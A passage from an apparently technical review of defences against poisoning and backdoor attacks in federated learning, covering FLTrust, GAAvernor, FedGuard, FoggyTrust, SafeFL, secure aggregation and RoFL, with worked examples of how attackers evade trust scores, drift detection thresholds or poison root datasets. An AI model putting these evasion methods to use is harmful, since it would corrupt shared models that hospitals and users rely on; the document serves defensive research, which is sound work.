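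The researchers added malicious clients only after the safe rounds, so the tests don't show what happens if an attacker is present from the start. The clustering step might leave out a few malicious clients whose updates form a small separate group. If their updates join the main group instead, they can widen the range of scores the server accepts. In the example, raising $\sigma$ from 0.05 to 0.10 would extend that range to 0.4–0.8. If the malicious clients form the larger, denser group, the server learns to treat their behaviour as normal and may later reject the honest clients.

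An operator could admit only clients it knows during the safe rounds, but GShield would then depend on trusted clients. Accidental corruption is harder to keep out. If a clinic regularly records one disease as another, its mistakes are present from the first round and can become part of what the server treats as normal.

### Learning which clients deserve credit

An attacker can also behave well at first and attack later, or switch back and forth. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Justinian's GAAvernor*, designed a defence that keeps adjusting its trust in each client. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. In each round, the program divides a fixed amount of credit among the clients, and the server moves the model from $\theta_t$ to

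$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i V_i$$

where $V_i$ is client $i$'s gradient, $\alpha_i$ is its credit and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. The reward is the resulting fall in loss on a small validation set:

$$R_t = f_B(\theta_t) - f_B(\theta_{t+1})$$

A small neural network sets the next credits using the previous credits, the clients' gradients, the model's parameters and the validation loss. It learns to maximise the total reward over five rounds, with later rewards counting slightly less.

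For a small step, the reward is approximately

$$R_t \approx \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i\langle\nabla f_B(\theta_t), V_i\rangle$$

A client therefore gets credit when its gradient agrees with the gradient on the validation set, which is close to the comparison FLTrust makes directly. If two clients have inner products of 2 and 1, giving all the credit to the first yields a reward of $2\lambda$, while an equal split yields $1.5\lambda$. A program that looked only one step ahead would give all the credit to one client. Pan and colleagues expect this to happen when the share of malicious clients fluctuates, in which case training is no better than using one honest client's data.

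Tests of the method used fewer than ten validation examples. In one task, ten clients each held restaurant reviews from a different US state, and the validation reviews came from elsewhere. With half the clients malicious, accuracy was above 80%, compared with 84.5% without an attack. The older rules did no better than guessing under the same attack. The method also withstood attackers who behaved honestly for the first 1,000 rounds.

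On MNIST, with 35 of 50 clients malicious, the 35 clients with the least credit were almost always the malicious ones (99.9% precision). But this attack was easy to recognise, because every malicious gradient was almost exactly 0.5 for every parameter. In a harder test, where attackers knew the distribution behind the validation examples, accuracy on a health-records task was about 65%, compared with 73.1% without an attack. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the exact examples could get full credit from the program, and that attacks on particular inputs remain an open problem.

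The method assumes that at least one client is always honest. Pan and colleagues suggest that the server could guarantee this by simulating an honest client. That is easy when all clients share one training set, but in federated learning the simulated client would need representative data, which amounts to a root dataset.

Their convergence theorem assumes IID data and leaves an error that doesn't shrink with more rounds:

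$$\sqrt{2}\,\|f\|_\infty\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P_m\|D)}$$

where $\|f\|_\infty$ is the largest possible loss and $\mathrm{KL}(P_m\|D)$ measures how far the validation distribution $P_m$ is from the true one, $D$. The researchers estimate this distance at about 0.1 for the health records. The remaining error could then be as much as 45% of the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is weak even when the method works reasonably well in practice. *ByGARS*, which also learns clients' reputations from server data, has a convergence proof for strongly convex losses and attackers who multiply their gradients by random noise.

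### Tracking a belief about each client

Palit's trust-aware Q-network estimates the probability that each client is malicious and updates it every round using Bayes' rule. Suppose the server starts with a 10% probability that a client is malicious, then observes a signal three times as likely from a malicious client as from an honest one. The probability rises to 25%. A second such signal raises it to 50%, and a third to 75%.

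Combining evidence across rounds can reduce false alarms, but only if each round brings new evidence. A specialist hospital's updates may look odd for the same reason every time, and a detector that applies Bayes' rule as if the rounds were independent would count each repetition as further evidence of malice.

In Palit's baseline experiment, the system became worse at identifying attackers over the extra rounds. Its score for ranking malicious clients as more suspicious than honest ones fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.50 in the fiftieth, which is no better than guessing, while the backdoor's success rate rose from 1% to 43%. In another test, removing the validation set increased the success rate only from 42.8% to 45.4%, so the validation signal contributed little.

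A Q-network is a neural network that predicts the long-term reward of each possible action, in this case raising, lowering or keeping a client's weight. Palit's reward includes how accurately the system penalises malicious clients and how often the backdoor succeeds. A real operator knows neither, unlike the designer of a simulation, so would have to train the network in simulation and hope that real attackers behave similarly. Palit compares the network with three other controllers, including one that acts at random, so the results don't show whether it improves on plain averaging.

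The system is also meant to work with secure aggregation, which Palit simulates by removing some of the signals. But the server must see a client's individual update to compute even the simplest remaining signal, the update's direction, and secure aggregation prevents this.

### Training a detector on simulated attacks

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on examples of both attacks and normal behaviour. It uses membership inference, a technique for determining whether a model's training data included a particular example. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so the server gives every client the same few clean examples to include in training, then checks whether each returned model is as confident about them as it should be.

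Before federated training begins, the server copies the clean examples 100 times and trains 100 "shadow" models on them, some normally and some under known attacks. It picks one normal model as the reference and calculates two numbers for each of the others: the average squared difference from the reference across all predicted probabilities, and the average difference in the probability of the correct class. For the second measure, if the reference gives the correct class 0.99 and another model gives it 0.30, the difference is 0.69. The server trains a simple classifier to separate normal models from attacked ones using these two numbers, then applies it to the clients' models.

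The clean examples make up only 0.01% of each dataset. That is six or seven images for MNIST, fewer than one per digit, and four or five for a collection of traffic signs with 43 classes. Jiang and colleagues require these images to be strictly clean, and an operator could easily check so few. But the server sends them to every client, including malicious ones. An attacker could keep its model confident about the shared images by training properly on them while poisoning the rest of its data. None of the seven attacks in the experiments was designed to do this.

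The main experiments had 30 clients, up to 90% of them malicious, with several kinds of attack in the same round. With 90% malicious clients and skewed data, FedGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on MNIST and FLTrust reached 27.4%, but FLTrust's root dataset was only the same six or seven images, instead of its usual 100. On traffic signs, FedGuard reached 87.3%, barely better than LFR's 86.7%. LFR removes clients according to their effect on validation loss, and it was given the number of malicious clients.

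FedGuard's result in one MNIST test is hard to reconcile with the described setup. With one honest client and seven malicious ones, FedGuard never accepted a malicious client, and the model reached 84.8% accuracy. But the data split should have put nearly all the images of each digit with one client, so the honest client would typically have had only one or two digits. A model trained on those and a few shared images shouldn't recognise most of the ten digits. The actual split may have been less skewed than described.

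### Ordinary changes that look like attacks

Honest updates become less alike as training progresses, because the part that their gradients share shrinks. If the shared part has length $c$ and each client's own part has length $s$ in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between two honest clients is about

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + s^2}$$

With $s = 1$, the similarity falls from 0.8 when $c = 2$ to 0.5 when $c = 1$. If GShield learned a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05 during its safe rounds, then with $z = 2$ it would later reject almost every honest client. This didn't happen in the published tests, so the similarities there evidently changed less.

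The central training run of Li, Cheng and colleagues reduces this problem because it provides examples from every stage of training, but those examples all come from one fixed dataset. If a new disease appears, the first hospitals to treat it will send updates unlike any the detector was trained on. The detector may reject those updates when the hospitals' data would be most useful.

A successful attack can make honest clients look abnormal. Jiang and colleagues describe how a disguised malicious update can enter the shared model. Honest clients then send unusually large updates because they are correcting the damage. A defence that looks for outliers may reject those corrections and accept more malicious updates, which damages the model further.

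The server could retrain its detector regularly, but it would need new examples of normal updates. If it uses updates that the old detector accepted, an attacker can stay just within the limits and gradually shift them. In the GShield example, an attacker who moved the mean by half a standard deviation at each retraining would move it by five standard deviations after ten retrainings. Sameera and colleagues leave both adaptive attackers and updating the profile to future work. The operator could prevent this drift by supplying new clean data, but would have to keep collecting and checking it for as long as training continues.

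## When the trusted data are unrepresentative, poisoned or too few

An operator's staff can produce clean examples by using the product, as Google's employees did when they typed on Gboard, but people at a technology company probably write differently from most of the keyboard's users. Hired workers can label digits or photographs of cars cheaply, but labelling tumours requires specialists, who are expensive and sometimes disagree.

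Reusing data from earlier training avoids collecting more. Perifanis and Pavlidis, for example, took their 1,000 root sketches from examples on which the model had already trained. But a model usually fits such examples well, so its gradient on them tends to be small and may be a poor guide to what it still has to learn. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* suggests using data from test clients and beta users, which should be closer to normal use, but an attacker can volunteer as a beta user. Public datasets and synthetic examples are often the easiest to obtain, but they may differ most from the clients' data.

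### A root dataset skewed towards one class

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with root datasets that had too many examples of one class. Each dataset had 100 examples, with a set share from that class and the rest picked at random from the other classes. With ten equally common classes, a share of 0.1 matches the overall distribution. At a share of 0.8, the root dataset has 80 examples of one class and two or three of each of the others. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 when 20% of clients are malicious.

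| Share of one class | No attack | Label flipping | Trim attack | Attack optimised against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

FLTrust tolerated moderate skew in its root dataset fairly well. When one class made up 40% of that dataset, four times the correct share, the error under the optimised attack was only seven percentage points higher than with a balanced root dataset. At 80%, the model did no better than random guessing, even without an attack.

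The results at a share of 0.6 are the most worrying in practice. Without an attack, the error was only three points higher than with balanced data, so an operator might not notice a problem, but FLTrust no longer protected the model against the two strongest attacks. The optimised attack raised the error even more on other datasets, from 0.15 to 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST with a share of 0.6 and from 0.11 to 0.90 on MNIST-0.5 with a share of 0.8. Good accuracy in normal training is therefore no evidence that a root dataset is good enough to defend the model.

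FLTrust's rescaling step probably helps explain the collapse. If all the root examples belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class has almost no loss on them. The server's own update then shrinks to nearly zero, and the server scales every client's update down to the same size, so training stops at a useless model. When one class makes up 0.8 of the root examples, they favour that prediction less strongly, but perhaps still enough for a model to get stuck on it early in training.

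*XFED* (2026) likewise finds that a more biased root dataset lowers FLTrust's accuracy and makes it more vulnerable to attack. Cao and colleagues changed only the number of examples in each class, and took the examples from the same pool as the clients' data. Their tests don't show what happens if, for example, a hospital's scanner produces different images from the scanner used for the root dataset.

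### Groups that a small sample misses

Even a perfectly random root dataset can leave out a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the chance that 100 random examples include none of its members is

$$(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 37\%$$

There is another 37% chance that they include exactly one. The operator would need about 300 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one. If there are ten such groups, the chance that 100 examples include members of all ten is about 1%.

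Suppose a model's first parameter matters for all patients and its second only for those with a rare disease. No patient in the root dataset has the disease, so the server's update is (1, 0). A hospital that treats the disease sends (0.2, 1), and FLTrust gives this update a trust score of about 0.2. If 99 other hospitals each score 0.8, this hospital gets about 0.25% of the total weight, instead of the 1% it would get with equal weights.

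An attacker who sends (0.2, −1) gets the same score, because the root dataset contains no information about the second parameter. The server therefore gives less weight to the clients that could improve the model for the missing group, and attackers can damage the part of the model that group depends on. A loss test also can't tell whether a change to the second parameter helps or harms, and because Zeno penalizes long updates, the hospital can only lower its score by changing that parameter.

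An operator who knows about a group can add examples from it to the trusted data. If the group makes up 1% of the population, ten examples out of 100 would make it ten times too common, but the results on class skew suggest that FLTrust could tolerate this. Finding out that the group exists is harder, because its records are on clients' machines, where the operator can't see them.

### One root dataset for each group of clients

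*FoggyTrust* (June 2026) replaces the single root dataset with one for each group of similar clients. For instance, a keyboard app could have a root dataset for each state, because people in Wisconsin may write more like one another than like people in Alabama. An intermediate server, called a fog node, runs FLTrust within each group. The central server then combines the groups' updates without further trust scores, using FedAvg or a rule designed for non-IID data.

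The main tests had 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. Half of each client's images came from one main class, and the ten clients with the same main class formed a group. Each group had a root dataset of 100 images with the same skew as its clients' data. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. SCAFFOLD is a training method that corrects for clients drifting towards their own data.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust with FedAvg | FoggyTrust with SCAFFOLD |
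|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Label flipping | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Attack designed against Krum | 32.1 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| Trim attack | 32.6 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Scaled backdoor | 50.4 | 52.1 | 55.6 |

FoggyTrust's advantage is 16 to 20 percentage points under the two attacks in the middle of the table. But in the original CIFAR-10 tests, FLTrust's accuracy was 82% without an attack and stayed at 80% or more under the same attacks. The FoggyTrust researchers acknowledge they couldn't reproduce those results, and suspect that an undisclosed starting model or preprocessing step explains the gap. So FoggyTrust beat a version of FLTrust that performed far worse than the original. On MNIST, FoggyTrust with FedAvg gained about three points under the Trim attack, but on Fashion-MNIST it lost more than one.

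The researchers also tested FoggyTrust on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Karoo semi-desert, the Kruger savanna and the Serengeti grassland. Each place had ten clients and its own root dataset. Under the Trim attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, while FoggyTrust's fell from 64.6% to 60.3%.

Plain FedAvg, however, did best in all three settings (no attack, label flipping and the Trim attack). The researchers suggest that differences in weather, light and camera position within each place made the trust scores less reliable. They also had limited computing power and trained for only 200 rounds, compared with 1,500 on CIFAR-10. When an undefended model withstands an attack better than a defended one, the test mainly measures how much the defence harms the model. Here, that harm was much greater with one root dataset for all three landscapes than with one for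 each.

When it used FedAvg, FoggyTrust did worse than FLTrust against label flipping on all three standard datasets. The researchers explain that updates trained on wrong labels look plausible and agree with one another, and that a group of ten clients leaves less room for error than a federation of 100. If 20 malicious clients out of 100 are spread at random over ten groups, the chance that they make up half or more of at least one group is nearly one in four.

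FoggyTrust also used more trusted data, with 1,000 root examples instead of 100. When the researchers divided 100 examples among the ten groups on MNIST, accuracy without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%. They didn't test FLTrust with 1,000 examples, so some of FoggyTrust's advantage may come from having more data.

The operator must also know how to group the clients. The researchers grouped them by their most common class, which a real server can't observe. A client's location is easier to find out, but it may be only weakly related to the client's data.

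### Trusted data from other sources and generated data

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* tests server data that clearly differ from the clients' data. In one task, the model had to recognise handwritten letters and digits in 45 classes. The server had only 900 synthetic images, made by printing each character in a cursive font at five angles and four sizes. Many classes contained both the capital and small forms of a letter, but the server had only one of the two. In the other task, clients had CIFAR-10 images and the server had 900 photographs from another collection, which contained no frogs, one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Training on either server dataset alone gave an accuracy of only about 22%.

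A filter drops the half of the updates that seem to reduce the server's loss least. The server then takes the geometric median of the remaining models and briefly trains the result on its own examples. The table shows percentage accuracy when client data are moderately skewed. Half of the malicious clients flipped labels, and the other half reversed the signs of their updates.

| Version | Characters, no attack | Characters, 30% malicious | Characters, 60% malicious | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-10, 60% malicious |
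|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median alone | 85.8 | 83.0 | 4.1 | 73.8 | 66.1 | 9.0 |
| With the filter | 84.9 | 71.4 | 2.2 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 9.9 |
| With server training | 85.7 | 82.9 | 6.0 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 9.9 |
| With both | 84.7 | 84.6 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 52.9 |

With 60% of clients malicious, only the combination learned much. With 30% malicious, the filter alone made results worse because it also removed honest updates. The combination also lowered performance by one to two points when nobody attacked.

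Accuracy was sensitive to the weight the server gave to training on its own data. In the character task with 60% malicious clients, accuracy was 20.7% at a weight of 0.05 and 79.9% at a weight of 0.2. With a different filter, which rejected updates more than 90 degrees from the server's, a weight of 1 reduced accuracy to 61.1% even without an attack. The researchers explain that the model had settled where its loss on the server's data was low. The server rejected the clients' updates because they pointed away from that position, and learning stopped.

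The paper reports only overall accuracy, which could also hide a drop in accuracy on frogs, the missing class. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, the full method was 2.3 points less accurate than the geometric median. Frogs are a tenth of the test images, so a 23-point drop on frogs alone would produce the same difference.

Image generators can produce more realistic examples. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (2024) uses a validation set to identify and remove clients with unreliable labels. Replacing its real validation images with ones generated by Stable Diffusion lowered accuracy by at most 0.58 percentage points with IID data and 0.65 with non-IID data. The clients in this test had mislabelled data but weren't trying to deceive the server. Such generators learn from large collections of images, so they probably do better with everyday objects than with rare tissue samples.

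For data in tables, *GuardFed* starts with a few real records and generates more with a Gaussian copula. This method records the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns, then draws new rows with the same patterns. It can smooth out some of the noise in a small sample, but however many rows it generates, it can't add a group that the sample lacks, such as people with a rare disease.

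### Building trusted data from earlier models

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, generate the server's data without any real examples. Their method, SafeFL, uses the history of the shared model:

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models, averages the largest cluster and saves the result of each round.
2. It creates 100 artificial examples and adjusts both their inputs and their labels. The aim is that training a saved model on them for 15 steps should lead to the model saved 15 rounds later.
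3. In later rounds, it measures each client model's loss on these examples and rejects clients with unusual losses.

The examples only need to produce different losses for honest and malicious models, so they don't have to look like clients' data. In tests of four attacks with 30% of clients malicious, a version that keeps the clients in the largest cluster of losses classified 94 to 100% of clients correctly. FLTrust classified 71 to 89% correctly, and when nobody attacked, it wrongly flagged 11 to 25% of clients.

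These figures need some caution because some results in the same comparison are higher than the method should allow. Another version of SafeFL rejects every client whose loss is above the median, which is about half of them. When 30% of clients are malicious, it must wrongly reject at least 20% of all clients, so its detection accuracy can't exceed about 80%, but Dou and colleagues report 89 to 100%. With no attack, the limit is about 50%, but they report 92 to 99%.

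SafeFL also needs an honest majority from the start. If malicious clients form the largest cluster in the first rounds, the server builds its examples from a corrupted model's history, and the examples may favour malicious updates.

### Poisoned and outdated examples

Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned, which could happen if the operator collects it from the internet or an insider tampers with it. They say the operator can avoid this cheaply by having its employees create and label the examples. That removes the risk from web data, but one of those employees could be the insider.

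An insider could corrupt an entire class by relabelling just ten examples in a balanced root dataset of 100 examples and ten classes. Suppose a model's second parameter separates disease A from disease B. Honest clients send (1, 0.5), while malicious clients that have swapped the two labels send (1, −0.5). With clean root data, the server's update is (1, 0.5), so honest clients score 1 and malicious ones 0.6. If an insider swaps the same labels in the root dataset, the server's update becomes (1, −0.5), so malicious clients score 1 and honest ones 0.6.

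| Method | Malicious share at which the second parameter stops moving the right way |
|---|---|
| FLTrust with clean root data | 62.5% |
| Plain averaging | 50% |
| FLTrust with poisoned root data | 37.5% |

A poisoned root dataset can therefore make FLTrust easier to defeat than plain averaging. But if all the clients are honest, the insider in this example achieves nothing, because every client has the same score and the model still moves by (1, 0.5). FLTrust uses the server's update only to set scores and lengths, which limits what poisoned root data can do without malicious clients.

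Other designs don't have this protection. In the method that combines filtering with server training, the server trains directly on its own data, so an insider can influence the model without controlling any clients. The version of FLTrust used by Perifanis and Pavlidis applies the server's own update if every client scores zero. If an insider corrupted the root data so badly that all honest clients scored zero, the server would train on the corrupted data alone.

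Having two people label each example independently would expose one dishonest labeller, and for 100 examples it adds little work. It wouldn't help if someone altered the file afterwards, or if both labellers shared the same mistaken belief. Cao and colleagues suggest, as future work, dividing the root dataset into parts with different levels of trust. Examples that several employees have checked could, for instance, count for more than examples from the web.

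An attacker may also be able to plant examples in data gathered from the web. Planted images could carry a backdoor's trigger and the attacker's chosen label, leading the server to favour updates that contain the backdoor. An attacker could also download the same collection, breaking the secrecy that Zhao and Wan's proof requires.

Clean data can also go out of date. Employees who typed sample messages in 2019 would not have written "COVID-19", a name that didn't exist until February 2020. Clients whose users began typing it would have been in the same position as the hospital with the rare disease. A larger sample from 2019 would not have helped. If 10% of current examples involve something new, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include some of them, while the old dataset has none. The operator therefore has to keep replacing the clean data, as with a detector's training examples.

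### Does server-held data defeat the purpose?

A defence can collect root data without contradicting the purpose of federated learning, because the data need not come from clients. If employees write the messages, or the operator uses a public dataset, clients reveal nothing beyond the updates that federated learning already requires.

That answers the objection about privacy, but critics also doubt that a server can get suitable data at all. Dou and colleagues argue that because clients' data stay on their devices, it is difficult or impossible for the server to know their distribution well enough to match it. *GuardFed* argues that a single server often cannot collect enough clean data. Cao and colleagues, however, think a server can often collect a root dataset, because FLTrust needs only about 100 examples and tolerates some mismatch with the clients' data.

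Part of this disagreement is about how many examples a defence needs. In *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels*, a validation set of 1 to 5% of the federation's total data was enough for significant improvements. For a federation with 50,000 examples, that would be 500 to 2,500. Employees could label that many if the task is easy, but labelling could be too expensive for medical images that need a specialist.

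Server data can help protect a model even when they are too poor to train a good one. This was true of FLTrust's 100 root examples and of the server datasets that gave about 22% accuracy when used alone. These results count against another objection, that a server with representative data wouldn't need clients.

Making the trusted data representative is harder, because data from outside the client population protect clients' privacy but may not resemble their data. An operator could instead pay a random sample of clients to donate some examples. Donors would give up some privacy by choice, and their data would probably be closer to normal use than messages written by staff. But people with a stigmatised illness may be especially likely to refuse, and if they all did, the root dataset would have none of their records, however many other people donated.

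## Why client data cannot be checked where they are stored

Li and colleagues developed their loss-based weighting because they doubted that a defence could rely on trusted clients or verified samples, arguing that the credibility of both is usually not guaranteed. The data stay on the clients' machines, so the server doesn't detect corrupted data and can't measure data quality.

Li and colleagues also raise this objection against FLTrust, but it only partly applies there. The operator can inspect every example in a root dataset, but can't check whether those examples resemble the clients' data. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, add that even if all clients' data were IID, nobody would know it, because the data are private. An operator therefore can't confirm that the data are IID, which many defences assume.

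The objection applies fully to trusted clients, whose records the operator never sees. Cryptography, secure hardware, audits and privacy-preserving statistics can each reveal something different about a client without exposing all its data.

### What the server receives

An attacker who controls a client's machine can falsify everything it sends, including its update, its number of examples and any losses or test results.

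Honest updates contain information about the data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. Such a model typically has at least one parameter for each word, and training changes that parameter only if the user typed the word. The server could therefore read a list of recently typed words from the update.

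An operator could in theory use this leak to inspect clients' data, but federated learning is meant to prevent such inspection. The method would also fail against an attacker, who can fabricate an update to make it seem that their data contain any words they choose.

### Hiding each update in a sum

Secure aggregation prevents this leak by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. In the simplest version, which Bonawitz and colleagues describe, each pair of clients agrees on a random number called a mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

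Suppose three clients each propose a change to one parameter. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 119 becomes 19 and −12 becomes 88.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +30 (with B), +85 (with C) | 19 |
| B | 6 | −30 (with A), +12 (with C) | 88 |
| C | 50 | −85 (with A), −12 (with B) | 53 |

The numbers sent add up to 160, which wraps to 60, the correct sum of the three updates. The server can't tell that C's update was much larger than the others, because if all three clients had proposed 20, some other set of masks would have produced the same messages.

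A practical version must also handle phones that lose their connection. If C drops out before sending its number, the server has 19 and 88, which add up to 7 after wrapping instead of the 10 that A and B proposed, because the two masks they share with C have not cancelled. Clients therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that enough of the remaining clients can together reveal a missing client's masks.

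The server could exploit this by receiving C's number, claiming that C had dropped out, and using the revealed masks to uncover C's update. Each client therefore adds a second mask that it shares with nobody directly. The other clients will help the server remove either C's shared masks or its second mask, but never both. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client in the full protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

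This kind of masking is just as useful for medical records. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies it to models trained on recordings of brain activity.

Defences that need to see individual updates, such as FLTrust, Zeno and Krum, can't work when those updates are masked. The server can still test the combined model, as BaFFLe does, but it can't tell which client was responsible if the model gets worse. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters under secure aggregation, and that a server without validation data may struggle to notice.

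### Computing trust scores on hidden updates

One solution is to divide the work between two servers. Client C could split its update of 50 into 73 and 77, which add up to 50 modulo 100, and send one number to each server. Neither number alone reveals anything about the update, but the servers can jointly compute scores and a weighted average.

*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) describes SecureFL, which runs FLTrust in this way, and AegisFL, which handles several aggregation rules. Both assume that the two servers never pool what they receive. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes such an arrangement as hard to achieve in practice. An operator would need a partner that clients trust to stay independent, and two servers rented from the same cloud provider might not reassure them.

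With a single server, clients can instead prove that their updates meet the server's standard by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the server trains a reference model on clean data and sends it to the clients. Each client then proves that its model is close enough to the reference in direction and distance.

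VFEFL also has clients prove how well they agree with a model trained on the server's clean data, but it uses the result as a weight. If $W_0$ is the server's model and $W_i$ is client $i$'s model, the new shared model $W$ is

$$W^* = \sum_i \max\left(0, \frac{\langle W_i, W_0\rangle}{\langle W_i, W_i\rangle}\right) W_i, \qquad W = \frac{\|W_0\|}{\|W^*\|}\,W^*$$

Each client calculates its own weight, encrypts its model and proves that the weight is correct for the encrypted model. It also supplies part of a decryption key that lets the server decrypt the weighted sum of the models but none of the individual models. This technique is called functional encryption, and the proofs make it verifiable.

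Each term in the sum has length $\|W_0\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the client's model and the server's. This is the same as FLTrust's trust score multiplied by its rescaled update, except that the VFEFL formula compares whole models instead of updates. The models all start each round from the same parameters, so they point in similar directions.

Suppose the shared model is (10, 0), and both the server and an honest client train it to (10, 1). A malicious client returns (10, −1). Its update is the opposite of the server's, so FLTrust would give it a score of zero. But the cosine between the malicious client's model and the server's is about 0.98, so VFEFL gives the malicious client almost full weight. The new shared model is about (10.05, 0.01), so the malicious client has cancelled nearly all the progress on the second parameter.

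Cai and colleagues report that VFEFL stayed accurate on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 under random, scaled and optimised attacks by 20% of clients, and under label flipping by 10%. Those tests don't isolate this weakness, and the convergence theorem gives only a weak guarantee. Under assumptions that include IID data and a strongly convex loss, the final model's distance from the best model $W^{opt}$ is at most $2\|W^{opt}\|$, which is twice the distance from $W^{opt}$ to a model with every parameter set to zero.

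### What encrypted scoring costs

Cai and colleagues timed one round of MNIST training on a laptop processor. Local training took 99 seconds, and encrypting the model and producing the proof took another 88. The server then needed 594 seconds to verify the encrypted models and 1,015 seconds to combine and decrypt them. At about 27 minutes per round, 100 rounds would take the server around 45 hours. Cai and colleagues consider this acceptable, and a proper server would be faster. However, encryption time grows with the number of parameters.

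VFEFL doesn't need a second server, but it assumes that its server follows the protocol, even if the server tries to learn what it can from the messages. It also assumes that at least two clients are honest. The server learns each client's weight, which reveals a little about that client's model, but Cai and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to reconstruct the model.

Both single-server methods also reveal the server's reference model to clients, who need it to calculate or prove their scores. In VFEFL, a client with no data could return this model and receive a weight of 1. A malicious client could start from it and add a small harmful change. The proof would be valid in both cases, because it shows only that the client calculated its weight correctly.

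### Proving that an update is within limits

RoFL has each client prove something simpler, that the length of its update is within a set limit. The client first sends a commitment, a coded value that fixes the update without revealing it, so any later change would be detected. It then proves that the committed update is within the limit, and the server discards any update without a valid proof. RoFL also checks that the masks cancel, because a malicious client could otherwise corrupt the sum with inconsistent masks.

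A limit on the length of updates stops the crudest attacks. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, one malicious client among the 30 or 40 selected could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. The attack failed under a suitable limit, even when the attacker knew the limit and used one of three methods designed to work within it.

The right limit on update length changes during training, since honest updates usually shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the median of the lengths that clients report. These reports don't need proofs as long as most clients are honest, because a few false values can't move the median far.

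The limit worked less well against attacks on rare inputs. One attacker wanted the model to read European-style 7s, which have a bar through the stem, as 1s. Another wanted it to classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Even with the limit, one malicious client in every round was enough for these attacks to reach 50% success after 75 and 500 rounds, respectively. Attacks on ordinary 7s and on green cars stayed below 10% success.

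Lycklama and colleagues explain that honest clients rarely have examples of the rare inputs a backdoor targets, so their updates don't correct the model's mistake. The attacker also doesn't need to falsify an update, since training normally on wrongly labelled images planted these backdoors about as effectively. A model has to learn from rare examples to serve unusual users, which also makes it able to learn from false ones.

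They regard such attacks as a limited threat to phone apps, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all devices to be selected consistently. This reasoning doesn't hold for a federation of ten hospitals that all take part in every round. A hospital with wrong labels for a rare disease then sends an update in every round, and those updates can be normal in length.

### Other checks on hidden updates

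*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the operator choose the test. It can be any public calculation on a single update, including the one Zeno++ uses, but it can't compare clients' updates with one another as Krum does. Clients check each other's proofs under the server's supervision, using a method called secret sharing.

For example, a client can hide the number 5 in the line $5 + 3x$ and give four other clients the points at $x = 1, 2, 3$ and $4$, which are 8, 11, 14 and 17. One point reveals nothing about the 5, but any two determine the line and therefore the 5. If one of the four clients lies about its value, the other three values still fall on a line, so the false one can be identified. Each client can also add up the points it holds for different updates, and the server can use these totals to recover the sum of the updates without seeing any single one.

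To stop several malicious clients from pooling their points, EIFFeL uses curves that take more points to determine. If there are $n$ clients and $m$ are malicious, any $m$ points must be too few to reveal the curve, and the server must be able to correct $m$ false ones. These conditions require

$$2m < n - m$$

so fewer than a third of the clients can be malicious. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, EIFFeL trained an MNIST model as accurate as one without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds.

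EIFFeL removes invalid updates and continues with the rest. *Armadillo* and *OLYMPIA* describe another system, ACORN, that adds zero-knowledge proofs to secure aggregation. According to *Armadillo* (2025), the server in one version of ACORN can detect a cheating client but may be unable to complete the round. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues warn that an attacker could stop training under such a design by cheating in every round. *OLYMPIA* (2023) compares the speed of secure aggregation protocols but leaves out ACORN's proofs, so its results don't show how much time the proofs add.

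EIFFeL guarantees that it will include every honest client, but it defines honest clients as those whose updates pass the test. A hospital with unusual patients may follow every instruction and still fail the test. EIFFeL's proof, like the others, shows only that an update meets the operator's standard, not whether the standard is fair to that hospital or whether the hospital's diagnoses are correct.

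### Proving which program ran

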